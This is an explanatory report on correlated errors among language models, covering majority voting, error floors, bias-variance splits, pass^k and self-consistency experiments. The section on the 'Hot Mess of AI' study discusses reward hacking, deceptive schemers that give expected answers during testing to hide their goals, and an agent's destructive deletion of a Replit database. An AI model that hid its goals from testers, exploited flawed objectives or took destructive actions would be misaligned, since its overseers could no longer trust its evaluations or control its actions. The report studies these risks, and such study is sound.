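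Versions built by different methods can, in principle, fail together less often than independent versions would. This is possible because the covariance between two methods' failure rates can be negative, while the variance of a single method's failure rate cannot. Suppose half the inputs test a program's timing and half test its rounding. Method A's versions fail on 8% of the timing inputs and 2% of the rounding inputs, and method B's do the reverse, so every version fails on 5% of inputs overall. Two independent versions would both fail on 0.25% of inputs. Two versions from the same method both fail on 0.34%, but a pair with one version from each method both fail on only 0.16%, because each method is strongest where the other is weakest.

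*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later extension of both models, concludes that the covariance is unlikely to be negative in practice. Even if it is not negative, the result for a single population remains the worst case. Since (*t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub>)² is never negative, the joint failure rate of a mixed pair cannot exceed the average of the rates for two A versions and two B versions. A mixed pair can still be worse than two versions from the better method if the other method is bad enough.

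### Shared difficulty and the error floor

The mixed test has only two levels of difficulty. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a model in which difficulty varies continuously, and they apply it to groups of language models answering true-or-false questions. Each question has a hidden value *U* that all the models share, and each model *j* adds a random value ξ<sub>j</sub> of its own. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The two combine into a hidden score,

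$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\xi_j$$

and the model answers wrongly when its score falls below a threshold, set so that its overall error rate comes out right. A low *U* means a hard question. The number ρ is the latent correlation, the correlation between the hidden scores of two models. At ρ = 0 the models have nothing in common, and at ρ = 1 they always err together.

Once *U* is fixed, the models err independently, so in a very large group the share of wrong votes settles at a value that depends only on *U*. The vote fails when that share exceeds one half, which happens on the questions where *U* is low enough. If every model is right with probability *p*, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the error rate of an infinitely large group is

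$$\text{error floor} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

If each model is 80% accurate, adding more models can't bring the error rate of a majority vote below about 4.6% at a latent correlation of 0.25, or 11.7% at 0.5. At 0.9 the limit is 18.8%, only about 1.2 percentage points below the 20% error rate of a single model.

A different rule for combining the votes would not lower this floor. Turkmen and colleagues prove that majority voting is the best rule in their model, which treats all voters alike and true and false statements alike. A rule that recognized the misleading questions might reverse the verdict on them, but it would need information beyond the votes.

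To check the model against real data, the researchers asked 12 language models true-or-false questions adapted from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They set the latent correlation of each pair to match how often both language models were wrong. They then simulated errors from the fitted model and counted how many of the 12 language models were wrong at once. The counts closely matched the real ones, which is decent evidence for the model because fitting pairs does not guarantee a good match for larger groups. The fitted correlations averaged 0.55 on the medical questions and 0.90 on a set of film reviews. The floor formula assumes that all language models are equally accurate and equally correlated. Real ones differ in both respects, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the limit for an actual group.

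The latent correlation is higher than *r*, the correlation between answers scored as right or wrong that is used in the formula for the effective number of votes, because reducing a continuous score to right or wrong loses information. For models with 80% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.29, and 0.25 corresponds to about 0.13. A developer who measured an *r* of 0.29 and mistakenly put it into the floor formula would expect an error floor of about 6%, when the model implies 11.7%.

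### When the vote is worse than its members

In the common-factor model, voting never does worse than a single voter if each voter is right more than half the time. Other patterns of error can make voting do worse. Suppose three voters only make errors in pairs, and each of the three possible pairs is wrong together on a different 10% of questions. Each voter is then wrong on 20% of questions, but the majority is wrong on 30%.

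The table compares this with other ways of distributing the same errors among three voters answering two-answer questions.

| How the errors fall | Error of each voter | Both voters in a given pair wrong | Correlation *r* | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same question | 20% | 0% | −0.25 | 0% |
| Independently | 20% | 4% | 0 | 10.4% |
| All three together on 10% of questions, one alone on another 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.375 | 10% |
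| Always exactly two together | 20% | 10% | 0.375 | 30% |
| Always all three together | 20% | 20% | 1 | 20% |

Two of the rows have the same accuracy and the same correlation, but the vote is wrong three times as often in one as in the other. In the worse group, the vote is less accurate than any single member, even though the effective number of votes, 1.7 in both groups, would suggest some benefit from voting. This supports Eckhardt and Lee's doubts about using a single coefficient. The vote's error rate depends on how often more than half the voters are wrong at once, which can't be calculated from pairwise correlations alone.

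The harm from correlated errors is limited. On 100 questions, three voters who each have a 20% error rate cast 60 wrong votes. Each wrong majority requires at least two wrong votes, so at most 30 majorities can be wrong. Voters who always err in pairs reach that maximum. In a group of any size, at least half the votes must be wrong for the result to be wrong, so the vote's error rate cannot exceed twice the members' average error rate. Seldin (2026) proves this standard bound in two lines in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*.

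Seldin gives another bound that accounts for pairs. It uses the probability that two voters picked at random, possibly the same one twice, are both wrong on a question. The vote's error rate is at most four times that probability. For a large group of independent voters who are each wrong 20% of the time, this bound is 16%, while the simpler one is 40%. A developer can estimate the bound from any set of questions with known answers, without assuming anything about why the voters fail together. But it is loose when joint errors are common, and it gives 53% for the three voters who err in pairs.

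Giving better voters more weight helps only if the weights account for the correlation. Turkmen and colleagues show that, with independent errors, the best weight for a voter in a two-answer vote is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the voter's accuracy. Under this rule, a voter with 90% accuracy outweighs five voters with 60% accuracy but loses to six. That is correct if the six are independent. But six copies of one model that always give the same answer provide only one vote's worth of evidence, and the rule still lets them overrule the much better voter.

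The same paper proves that if errors were independent, a developer limited to *k* models should take the *k* most accurate. With correlated errors, this may fill the group with near-duplicates. The researchers instead added one model at a time, choosing the one that contributed the most new information about the answer given the models already chosen. They then combined the votes by learning which answer was usually correct for each pattern of votes, a method that can discount duplicates. This method needs a lot of data because twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns. With about 6,700 questions to learn from, many patterns were rare or absent, and performance got worse for the largest groups.

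### How much correlation a large vote can tolerate

Several later jury theorems drop Condorcet's assumption of independence. In 1992 the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed that a majority still beats a single voter if the average correlation is low enough. For *N* voters who are each right with probability *p* above one half, a sufficient condition is

$$r < 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\cdot\frac{p-\tfrac14}{p^2}$$

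This follows from the variance formula and a standard inequality that limits how often a quantity can fall far below its average. For voters with 80% accuracy, the limit on *r* is about 0.10 with 25 votes and approaches 0.14 as the group grows. At 60% accuracy, the limit is only 0.028 even for a very large group. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and is far too strict for small groups. Three independent voters with 80% accuracy fail it, although voting clearly helps them.

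For very large groups, however, relaxing the limit requires further assumptions about how the errors are distributed. A theorem published by the statistician Philip Boland in 1989 shows why. Suppose every voter is right with probability *p*, but each follower copies a leader with probability *c* and otherwise votes independently. When the leader is wrong, the share of correct votes in a large group is (1 − *c*)*p*, so the majority is right only if that is more than one half. At 80% accuracy, this requires *c* to be below 0.375. The correlation between two followers is *c*², and 0.375² is 0.14, which is Ladha's limit. If the correlation is just below that limit, the vote approaches certainty as the group grows, but if it is just above, a large group is right only when the leader is, which is 80% of the time.

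The variance formula also shows that if *p* is above one half and the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. Resampling one model cannot shrink the correlation towards zero across a test, because the correlation depends on how difficulty varies between questions, which drawing more samples does not change. On the mixed test it stays at 0.25, nine times the limit for 60% accuracy.

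## How much of a model's error is random: evidence from repeated runs

On the mixed test, when one sample is wrong, another sample on the same question is also wrong 55% of the time, so a rerun would correct 45% of the model's failures. Researchers can estimate this figure for a real model by running it many times on questions with known answers. Hägele and colleagues did this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, using science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They ran the study in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since superseded all the commercial ones they tested.

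### Measuring the random share

To calculate error-incoherence, the researchers add up the variance on every question and divide it by the total error:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)}$$

It is 0 if the model never departs from its average behaviour and 1 if all its error comes from such departures.

Domingos's version of bias and variance for right-or-wrong answers doesn't work in this formula, because variance raises the error on some questions and lowers it on others. One alternative is the Brier score, which treats each answer as a list of probabilities, one per option, and measures its squared distance from a list with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

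On the scheduling puzzle from the start of the report, the model answers Thursday, the correct day, on seven runs out of ten and three other days once each. Its average list is 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a squared bias of 0.12, a variance of 0.48 and an error-incoherence of 0.8. On the eviction question, where nine answers out of ten are the same wrong number, the squared bias is 1.62, the variance is 0.18 and the error-incoherence is 0.1. For the two questions together, the error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error, 0.66/2.40, or about 0.28. This is closer to the eviction question's figure because that question contributes three times as much error.

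The puzzle has some bias under this measure because the average list gives Thursday only 0.7 instead of 1, even though a vote would get it right. The researchers' main multiple-choice results use a related measure based on cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The Brier score gave similar patterns.

In the coding tasks, each unit test either passes or fails. If a test passes on a share *q* of runs, its error is 1 − *q* and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so its error-incoherence (variance divided by error) is *q*. For many tests with equal weight, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would pass on a rerun. The mixed test therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.45.

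The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and openly available Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They also used 500 tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software, and questions such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objective.

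The variance estimates use at least 30 samples per question. In a test with 100 samples per question from o3-mini, estimates for a whole benchmark stabilized at about 30 samples, although estimates for individual questions may not. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from ten prompts with different worked examples, each sampled three times. The measured variance therefore includes the effect of changing the examples, which resampling one prompt would not remove.

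### Reasoning length, difficulty and model size

The researchers sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning and split them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the agent took. It started higher for o4-mini but rose more steeply for o3-mini.

The safety questions followed the same pattern. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every sample, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable. They also asked the safety questions without answer options. These open-ended replies had no single correct text, so the researchers could measure only their variance, which they did by converting each reply to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Replies generally varied more on questions that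 prompted longer reasoning.

Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain these results. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split each task's runs by number of actions.

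They also raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer. This improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget may give a model more chances to backtrack and correct itself, but the companies do not publish how these settings work.

The effect of model size on the random share of error depended on question difficulty. Among the Qwen3 models on MMLU, larger models made fewer errors in every difficulty group. The random share of their error fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call that last trend noisy. On the hardest questions, bias fell with size about as fast as on other questions, but variance fell much more slowly. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, while Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.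 Reasoning length predicted the random share of error better than model size did.

In the experiment with small models trained to find the lowest point of a mathematical surface, bias also fell faster than variance as the models grew. The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial language model. They ran at temperature 0, so the variance came from using 4,096 different starting points, and repeating a run from the same point would not have reduced the error. The experiment is therefore evidence about how well a model follows a long path from different starting points.

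The paper also includes a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, in which five people ranked 60 entities (animals, humans, organizations and AI models) by intelligence and another six ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey is weak evidence about AI because so few people took part, and it measures opinions rather than errors.

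### Averaging up to 32 answers

To test how far repetition reduces error, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. Each answer gave a probability for every option. They averaged the probabilities over ensembles of *E* answers and compared ten non-overlapping ensembles of each size, which allowed sizes up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, and the bias did not change.

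The arithmetic for averaging independent estimates predicts exactly this. The result confirms that o4-mini's answers to a question behaved like independent draws, but it would have been surprising to find anything else. Its practical use is in estimating what averaging can achieve. If a share *s* of the error comes from variance, averaging *E* answers leaves this fraction of the original error:

$$1 - s + \frac{s}{E}$$

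Averaging 32 answers leaves 22.5% of the error when error-incoherence is 0.8, and about 90% when it is 0.1. The error-incoherence of single answers is therefore the largest share of the error that averaging can remove.

Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging is impractical for agents that act in the world, because people usually can't reset the world between attempts. They add that variance usually builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. They expect other forms of error correction to reduce variance too, but they directly tested only averaging.

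### When the objective itself is wrong

Averaging leaves the bias in place. Hägele and colleagues write its two parts, the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended, as

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The label "mesa" comes from "mesa-optimizer", a term for a trained model that itself pursues an objective, and "spec" is short for specification.

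The researchers expect variance and the mesa part of the error (consistent departures from the training objective) to approach zero as models become more capable, since more capable models get better at what their training rewards. If developers specify that objective badly, better training would not remove the spec part, which is the gap between the objective and what they intended. The spec part would then eventually make up most of the error, so the researchers want more work on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the objective.

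This is a prediction that their experiments could not test. They believe their tasks had no meaningful gap between the objective and the intention, because everybody wanted the correct answer. A benchmark with an answer key can't measure how often developers write a bad answer key.

### Objections to the study

The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the AI to have. Critics objected to several steps in this argument, including the use of a ratio.

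Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the dangerous part of the error is. Suppose a new model reduces squared bias from 5 units to 0.1 and variance from 5 units to 0.9. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, although both kinds of error have fallen. It would also rise to 90% if squared bias stayed at 5 and variance grew to 45. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error-incoherence of 0%.

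Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken program. He replied that AI companies already work hard to reduce total error, so the paper is about what the remaining failures will look like. He also argued that a model whose errors are mostly variance is safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and change over time. Such variation would make a long plan against its developers harder to carry out, but it offers little protection when a single bad action does the damage, as in the Replit database deletion.

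A lower success rate alone would reduce error-incoherence, since a unit test that passes on 80% of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.8 and one that passes on 20% has 0.2. This arithmetic doesn't support another complaint, that the main result is obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes are random. One possible explanation for the observed pattern is that a model's few errors on easy questions come mostly from questions it always gets wrong.

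A stronger objection is that difficulty and reasoning length are still confounded, even when long and short samples are compared for the same question. A short argument may be able to support only one answer to that question, while a long one could support several. Longer samples would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. Critics who raised this objection accepted that longer reasoning correlates with less consistency but doubted that it is the cause. The reasoning-budget experiment was the only one in which the researchers deliberately lengthened commercial models' reasoning, and error-incoherence mostly fell, which supports the critics' doubt.

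Critics also questioned whether wrong answers to test questions are evidence of a model's goals. A small model that misses the lowest point of a surface is unable to find it, which is different from having another goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends measured on small systems have often continued in much larger ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence. However, the trends that have held up best concern a model's average error in predicting text, and it is an open question whether the split between bias and variance is equally regular.

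The sharpest disagreement concerned deceptive schemers, models that hide their goals during testing. Critics said the paper assumed such models would not arise. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would count as bias, because it would consistently cause outcomes its developers did not want. That is correct for the outcomes it eventually causes. During a test, though, a successful schemer gives the expected answers and adds nothing to bias or variance, so low measured bias is not evidence against scheming.

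Some critics thought the researchers had overstated the link between model size and incoherence. In their revised blog post, the researchers call that link inconsistent and describe the link between longer reasoning and incoherence as their most robust finding.

### Success on every run

Measuring error-incoherence requires enough samples to separate bias from variance. Researchers who study agents often use a simpler measure, pass^k ("pass hat k"), from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent deals with customers of a shop or an airline. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* separate runs of a task, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that it succeeds on at least one.

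If an agent succeeds on *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimates are

$$\text{pass}^k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on six runs out of eight. There are 56 ways to choose three of those runs, and 20 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/56, or about 0.36. Only two runs failed, so every choice includes at least one success and pass@3 is 1. Pass@3 is the relevant figure for a programmer who can test three attempts and keep one that works, while pass^3 matters to a shop whose agent has to handle the same kind of refund correctly for three customers in a row.

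GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of single runs in the shop setting, but its pass^8 (the chance of solving a task in all eight runs) was only about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if the model had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it always solved the same 61% of tasks. The actual figure indicates that it solved some tasks reliably and others only sometimes.

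Some of that variation came from the customer, played by another language model that could word the same request differently on each run. Errors in the benchmark can also look like systematic failures by the agent, because an agent that does a flawed task properly may still fail on every run. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

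### How consistent newer agents are

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on those airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks. The newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from spring 2026. They scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-one split scores 0.36, and a three-two split scores 0.04.

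Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in different orders. The researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it, so agents may be less consistent at higher temperatures.

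Five runs give only a rough estimate of consistency on any one task. An agent with a 50% chance of success would score 0.2 on average by this formula, although its true consistency is 0. A high score can also mean that the agent fails every time, so a developer has to read it alongside accuracy.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) tested the current leading models on 100 software changes written by engineers. The researchers work for Toptal, which built the benchmark, and they selected tasks that were difficult for current models. Each model attempted every task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and every time on 9. GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15, so it solved fewer tasks than Opus 5.5 but was more likely to repeat a success.

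*AgentLens* (2026) ran an agent five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. The agent used GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because it could complete many of the scenarios but not reliably. The table compares the results. Its last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of failed runs that were on scenarios the agent completed at least once.

| Agent and study | Tasks | Succeeded every time | Mixed results | Failed every time | Share of failures on mixed tasks |
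|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Vrdoljak and colleagues | 100 | 9 | 38 | 53 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same study | 100 | 15 | 21 | 64 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, same study | 100 | 1 | 24 | 75 | 18% |
| GLM-5.1, *AgentLens* | 32 | 15 | 16 | 1 | 76% to 93% |

The share of failures that are clearly random ranges from about a sixth to more than three-quarters, largely because the tasks in each study differed in difficulty for the models tested. Neither set of tasks is a sample of ordinary work. The shares are also underestimates, because five failures in a row can still be bad luck. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran attempts that hit a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5, so their figures omit one way an agent can fail.

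A stable overall score can hide this variation. Fable 5.1's average score changed less between repetitions of the whole benchmark than any other model's, yet its scores on individual tasks varied the most, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same effect in repeats of earlier benchmark runs. Average scores barely changed, but agents tended to score lower on tasks they had originally passed and higher on tasks they had failed. Of 24 tasks that were passed at least once in five new runs, only 12 were passed every time. A developer who keeps a list of tasks that an agent has passed once should therefore expect the agent to fail some of them next time.

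Some failures persist across repeated runs. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of data-analysis tasks. In one category, 11 of them never got all three attempts right on any task. This alone doesn't show that the failures were systematic, because an agent that succeeded on two of the three attempts at every task would get the same result. But GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at all 18 tasks in a category where the right course was to divert from the usual procedure, so voting among those attempts could not have helped. In another category, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed all three.

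Repeated runs also make comparisons between models more accurate. In *Business Arena* (2026), each model ran a business ten times in the same simulated market. Differences between models accounted for 64.8% of the variation in results, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for the other 35.2%. The researchers estimate that 94% of the variation in ten-run averages reflects lasting differences between models, and their figures imply about 63% for single runs. The average is a better guide for choosing a model, but an owner who has the model run a real business still gets the result of a single run.

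## Voting experiments with repeated samples

When a task ends in a short answer, a user can draw many samples and take a vote. Since 2022, researchers have measured how much more accurate these votes are than single samples. Early studies found large gains, but later ones have found smaller gains on harder tests and none on some kinds of questions.

### How self-consistency works

In Wang and colleagues' method, the user writes a prompt containing a few worked examples, with the reasoning spelled out, so that the model also reasons in steps. The model answers the prompt many times at a temperature above 0, so that the samples differ from one another before the vote on final answers.

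In 2022, the method raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and by 11.0 points on SVAMP, a similar set (figures from the review *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025). These gains are now mostly of historical interest, because models then made many arithmetic slips that newer ones avoid.

The gains depended on wrong answers being scattered, as they were on the scheduling puzzle. Arithmetic slips also tend to scatter. Suppose the correct price of six notebooks after a discount is $15. One sample forgets the discount and gets $18, another applies it twice and gets $12.50, and a third multiplies wrongly and gets $14. These wrong answers all differ, while every correct calculation gives $15. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, voting helps with reasoning but not with recalling facts because a gap in knowledge, unlike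 these slips, makes every sample fail in the same way.

### Smaller gains on harder tests

A much larger set of repeated samples comes from 53 students on a graduate computer science course. Each student wrote their own prompts. They put questions to three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, drawing 50 samples each time. The questions came from GPQA, which has four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding (2026) analysed the resulting 265,000 answers in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, and Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed them in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the voting figures are calculated from the second paper's counts of wrong majorities.

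| Model and prompt | GPQA, one sample | GPQA, 50 votes | AIME, one sample | AIME, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.4 | 48.0 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.2 | 51.6 | 26.0 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason in steps | 55.0 | 58.1 | 37.5 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 38.5 | 40.2 | 16.3 | 22.9 |

Voting over fifty samples added between 0.6 and 3.1 points on GPQA and between 4.4 and 6.7 on AIME. The larger gains on AIME fit the explanation that voting helps when wrong answers are scattered, since a wrong calculation can end in any of a thousand numbers. The AIME gains can't be compared directly with the 17.9-point gain on GSM8K, because Wang and colleagues used a single answer at temperature 0 as their baseline, while the baseline in the table is the average sample.

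The GPT-4.1 models were not trained to reason at length before answering. A model that reasons this way can catch some of its own slips within one sample, which should leave fewer for a vote to correct. The averaging experiment with o4-mini, a reasoning model, doesn't show how much voting would still help, because it scored averaged probabilities instead of votes.

A smaller experiment by Ding puts an upper limit on the gain from voting for one recent model. Ding asked three Claude models 48 GPQA questions, ten times each. These models reason internally even when the user asks for a direct answer. On average, 94% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples gave the majority answer to their question. Voting changes only the samples that disagree with the majority, so it could have raised accuracy by at most 6 points. The actual gain was probably smaller, because some of those samples will have been right.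 For GPT-4.1, whose average agreement on GPQA was 89%, the same reasoning allows a gain of up to 11 points, but voting raised accuracy by 0.6 points.

### Five ways to combine votes, and no consistent gain

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting makes models more truthful when no program can check the answers. They used five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Every question had two possible answers. They took 100 questions each from BoolQ, which tests factual knowledge; Com2Sense, which asks whether a described scenario makes sense; and Predict-the-Future, which asks about events that happened after the models' training data ended. They also used 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems.

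Each model answered every question 25 times at temperature 0.7 and 25 times at temperature 1.0. The researchers also pooled the temperature-1.0 answers of all five models, giving 125 votes per question. They compared five rules for choosing an answer:

- the majority vote;
- the answer from the sample that reported the highest confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100;
- a vote weighted by that confidence;
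- a vote weighted by how popular each sample predicted its answer would be;
- the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the voters predicted.

Researchers developed the last rule for human crowds in which a minority knows the truth. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% of the crowd to agree. The other 20% know it is Harrisburg, but expect 80% of the crowd to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, but only 80% choose it, so the rule correctly rejects it.

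No rule consistently beat a single sample, either within one model or across the pooled models. The table shows percent accuracy at temperature 1.0, first for an average sample and then for a 25-vote majority. The study has no Com2Sense result for Gemma.

| Model | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Humanity's Last Exam | Predict-the-Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 → 61.0 | – | 27.3 → 28.7 | 52.6 → 53.8 |
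| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0 → 79.9 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 10.1 → 11.7 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 11.7 → 8.7 | 49.3 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 77.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 28.2 → 25.1 | 49.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 → 69.9 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 21.4 → 20.2 | 51.8 → 52.1 |

The more elaborate rules did no better. Weighting by confidence raised GPT-oss-120B's accuracy from 80% to 84% on BoolQ, but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 25% to 17% on the exam questions. On those questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The models were also much better at predicting how other samples would vote than at judging whether an answer was correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore suggest using predicted agreement to flag questions where a model should look something up or hand over to a person.

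The paper attributes the lack of gains to errors that samples and models share, and offers three pieces of evidence. The first is that the majority answer changed between the two temperatures in only 2.9% of 1,575 combinations of model and question. This shows that raising the temperature rarely changes which answer wins, and so rarely corrects a wrong one. The paper also concludes that a higher temperature does not make samples independent, but the figure doesn't show this, because independent samples also produce a stable majority when one answer has a clear lead.

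In a set of mathematics problems called MATH, the models gave the same wrong answer on 53% of the problems that several of them got wrong. An answer to a MATH problem can be almost any number or expression, so this is strong evidence that models share mistakes.

For the third, the researchers generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told each model to pick A, B, C or D after reading one. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than their general preferences for particular letters would predict. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at that chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest values were around 0.35. Shared knowledge cannot explain such agreement, so they attribute it to similar tendencies that the models acquired in training. One such tendency might be to copy a letter the model has just read.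 About three-quarters of random strings of that length contain a capital A, B, C or D, so two models that both tend to do this would often agree. The test shows that models can respond alike without knowing anything relevant, but it doesn't show how much this contributes to their errors on real questions.

### Why voting can work in mathematics without a verifier

Self-consistency improved accuracy on GSM8K and AIME by counting answers alone, and researchers used the answer key only to grade the result. Verifiers therefore cannot explain these gains. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that sampling many answers helps in mathematics because verifiers can filter out the wrong ones, which is true of best-of-n. In their own samples from MATH, the most common answer was correct on between 74% and 96% of problems, depending on the model.

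A better explanation is how the wrong answers are distributed. Two-answer questions are the least favourable setting for a majority vote, because every wrong vote goes to the same answer, though the researchers describe them as the most favourable. The prompts also asked for only a yes or no, so the samples contained no written reasoning in which separate mistakes could lead to different answers.

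The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam tested candidate questions on leading models and kept the ones the models failed. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the yes-or-no questions they kept are ones on which models tend to choose the same wrong answer. Newer models with similar training may well choose it too, which may explain why the paper reports an accuracy of 5.7% on these questions, or two out of 35, when coin tosses would get about half right. The result confirms that some questions mislead most models, but it can't be used to estimate how common such questions are, because the organizers selected for them.

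On the forecasting questions, single samples were right about half the time, as guesses would be. If the samples contain no information about an event, voting cannot add any, even when their errors are fully independent. Chance-level accuracy is therefore no evidence for or against shared errors.

The Com2Sense results are hard to interpret. Voting lowered the scores of three of the four models by more than 20 points. For the two GPT-oss models, a drop that large is possible only if at least about 40% of the samples were correct, on average, on questions where the majority was wrong. Majorities that narrow should often change when a model draws another 25 samples, yet the Com2Sense majorities changed between temperatures only 1.5% of the time. The researchers discarded replies without a recognizable answer and counted ties as "false", which may have contributed to these results.

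The study is also too small to rule out modest gains. With 100 questions in a set, the 95% confidence interval around the accuracy of a majority vote extends roughly 8 to 10 points either way, so a gain of two points, typical of the GPT-4.1 models on GPQA, would be hard to detect. The safest conclusion is that none of the five rules reliably corrects a model whose most common answer is wrong, whether or not a verifier exists for the subject.

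### Long documents

Language models often use material near the beginning or end of a long prompt better than material in the middle, a tendency known as position bias. As a result, repeated samples on a long document can all miss the same material. Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested how this bias affects repeated sampling. They used eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, and seven sets of summarizing and question-answering tasks. Average text length ranged from about 3,600 to 18,400 words across the sets.

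The models produced eight samples per task at temperature 1.0. Only one of the seven task sets, the multiple-choice reading test QuALITY, allowed an ordinary majority vote. On the other six, GPT-4o read the eight samples and picked the best. Three of the 56 combinations of model and task set improved significantly over a single answer. On QuALITY, no model improved significantly, and Llama-3.1-8B lost between 4.3 and 7.8 points. For the single answers, the models always chose the most likely next token, so the higher temperature, rather than the voting, may explain some of the losses.

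A second experiment isolated the effect of position. The researchers gave the models 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document at the beginning, middle or end. With 30 documents, Qwen-2.5-7B was about 15 points less accurate when the document was in the middle than when it was at either end. When the models had to name the document that contained the answer, accuracy fell steadily the later that document appeared. In nearly 60% of cases with 30 documents and the right one at the end, none of the eight samples named it, so no method of combining those samples could have identified it.

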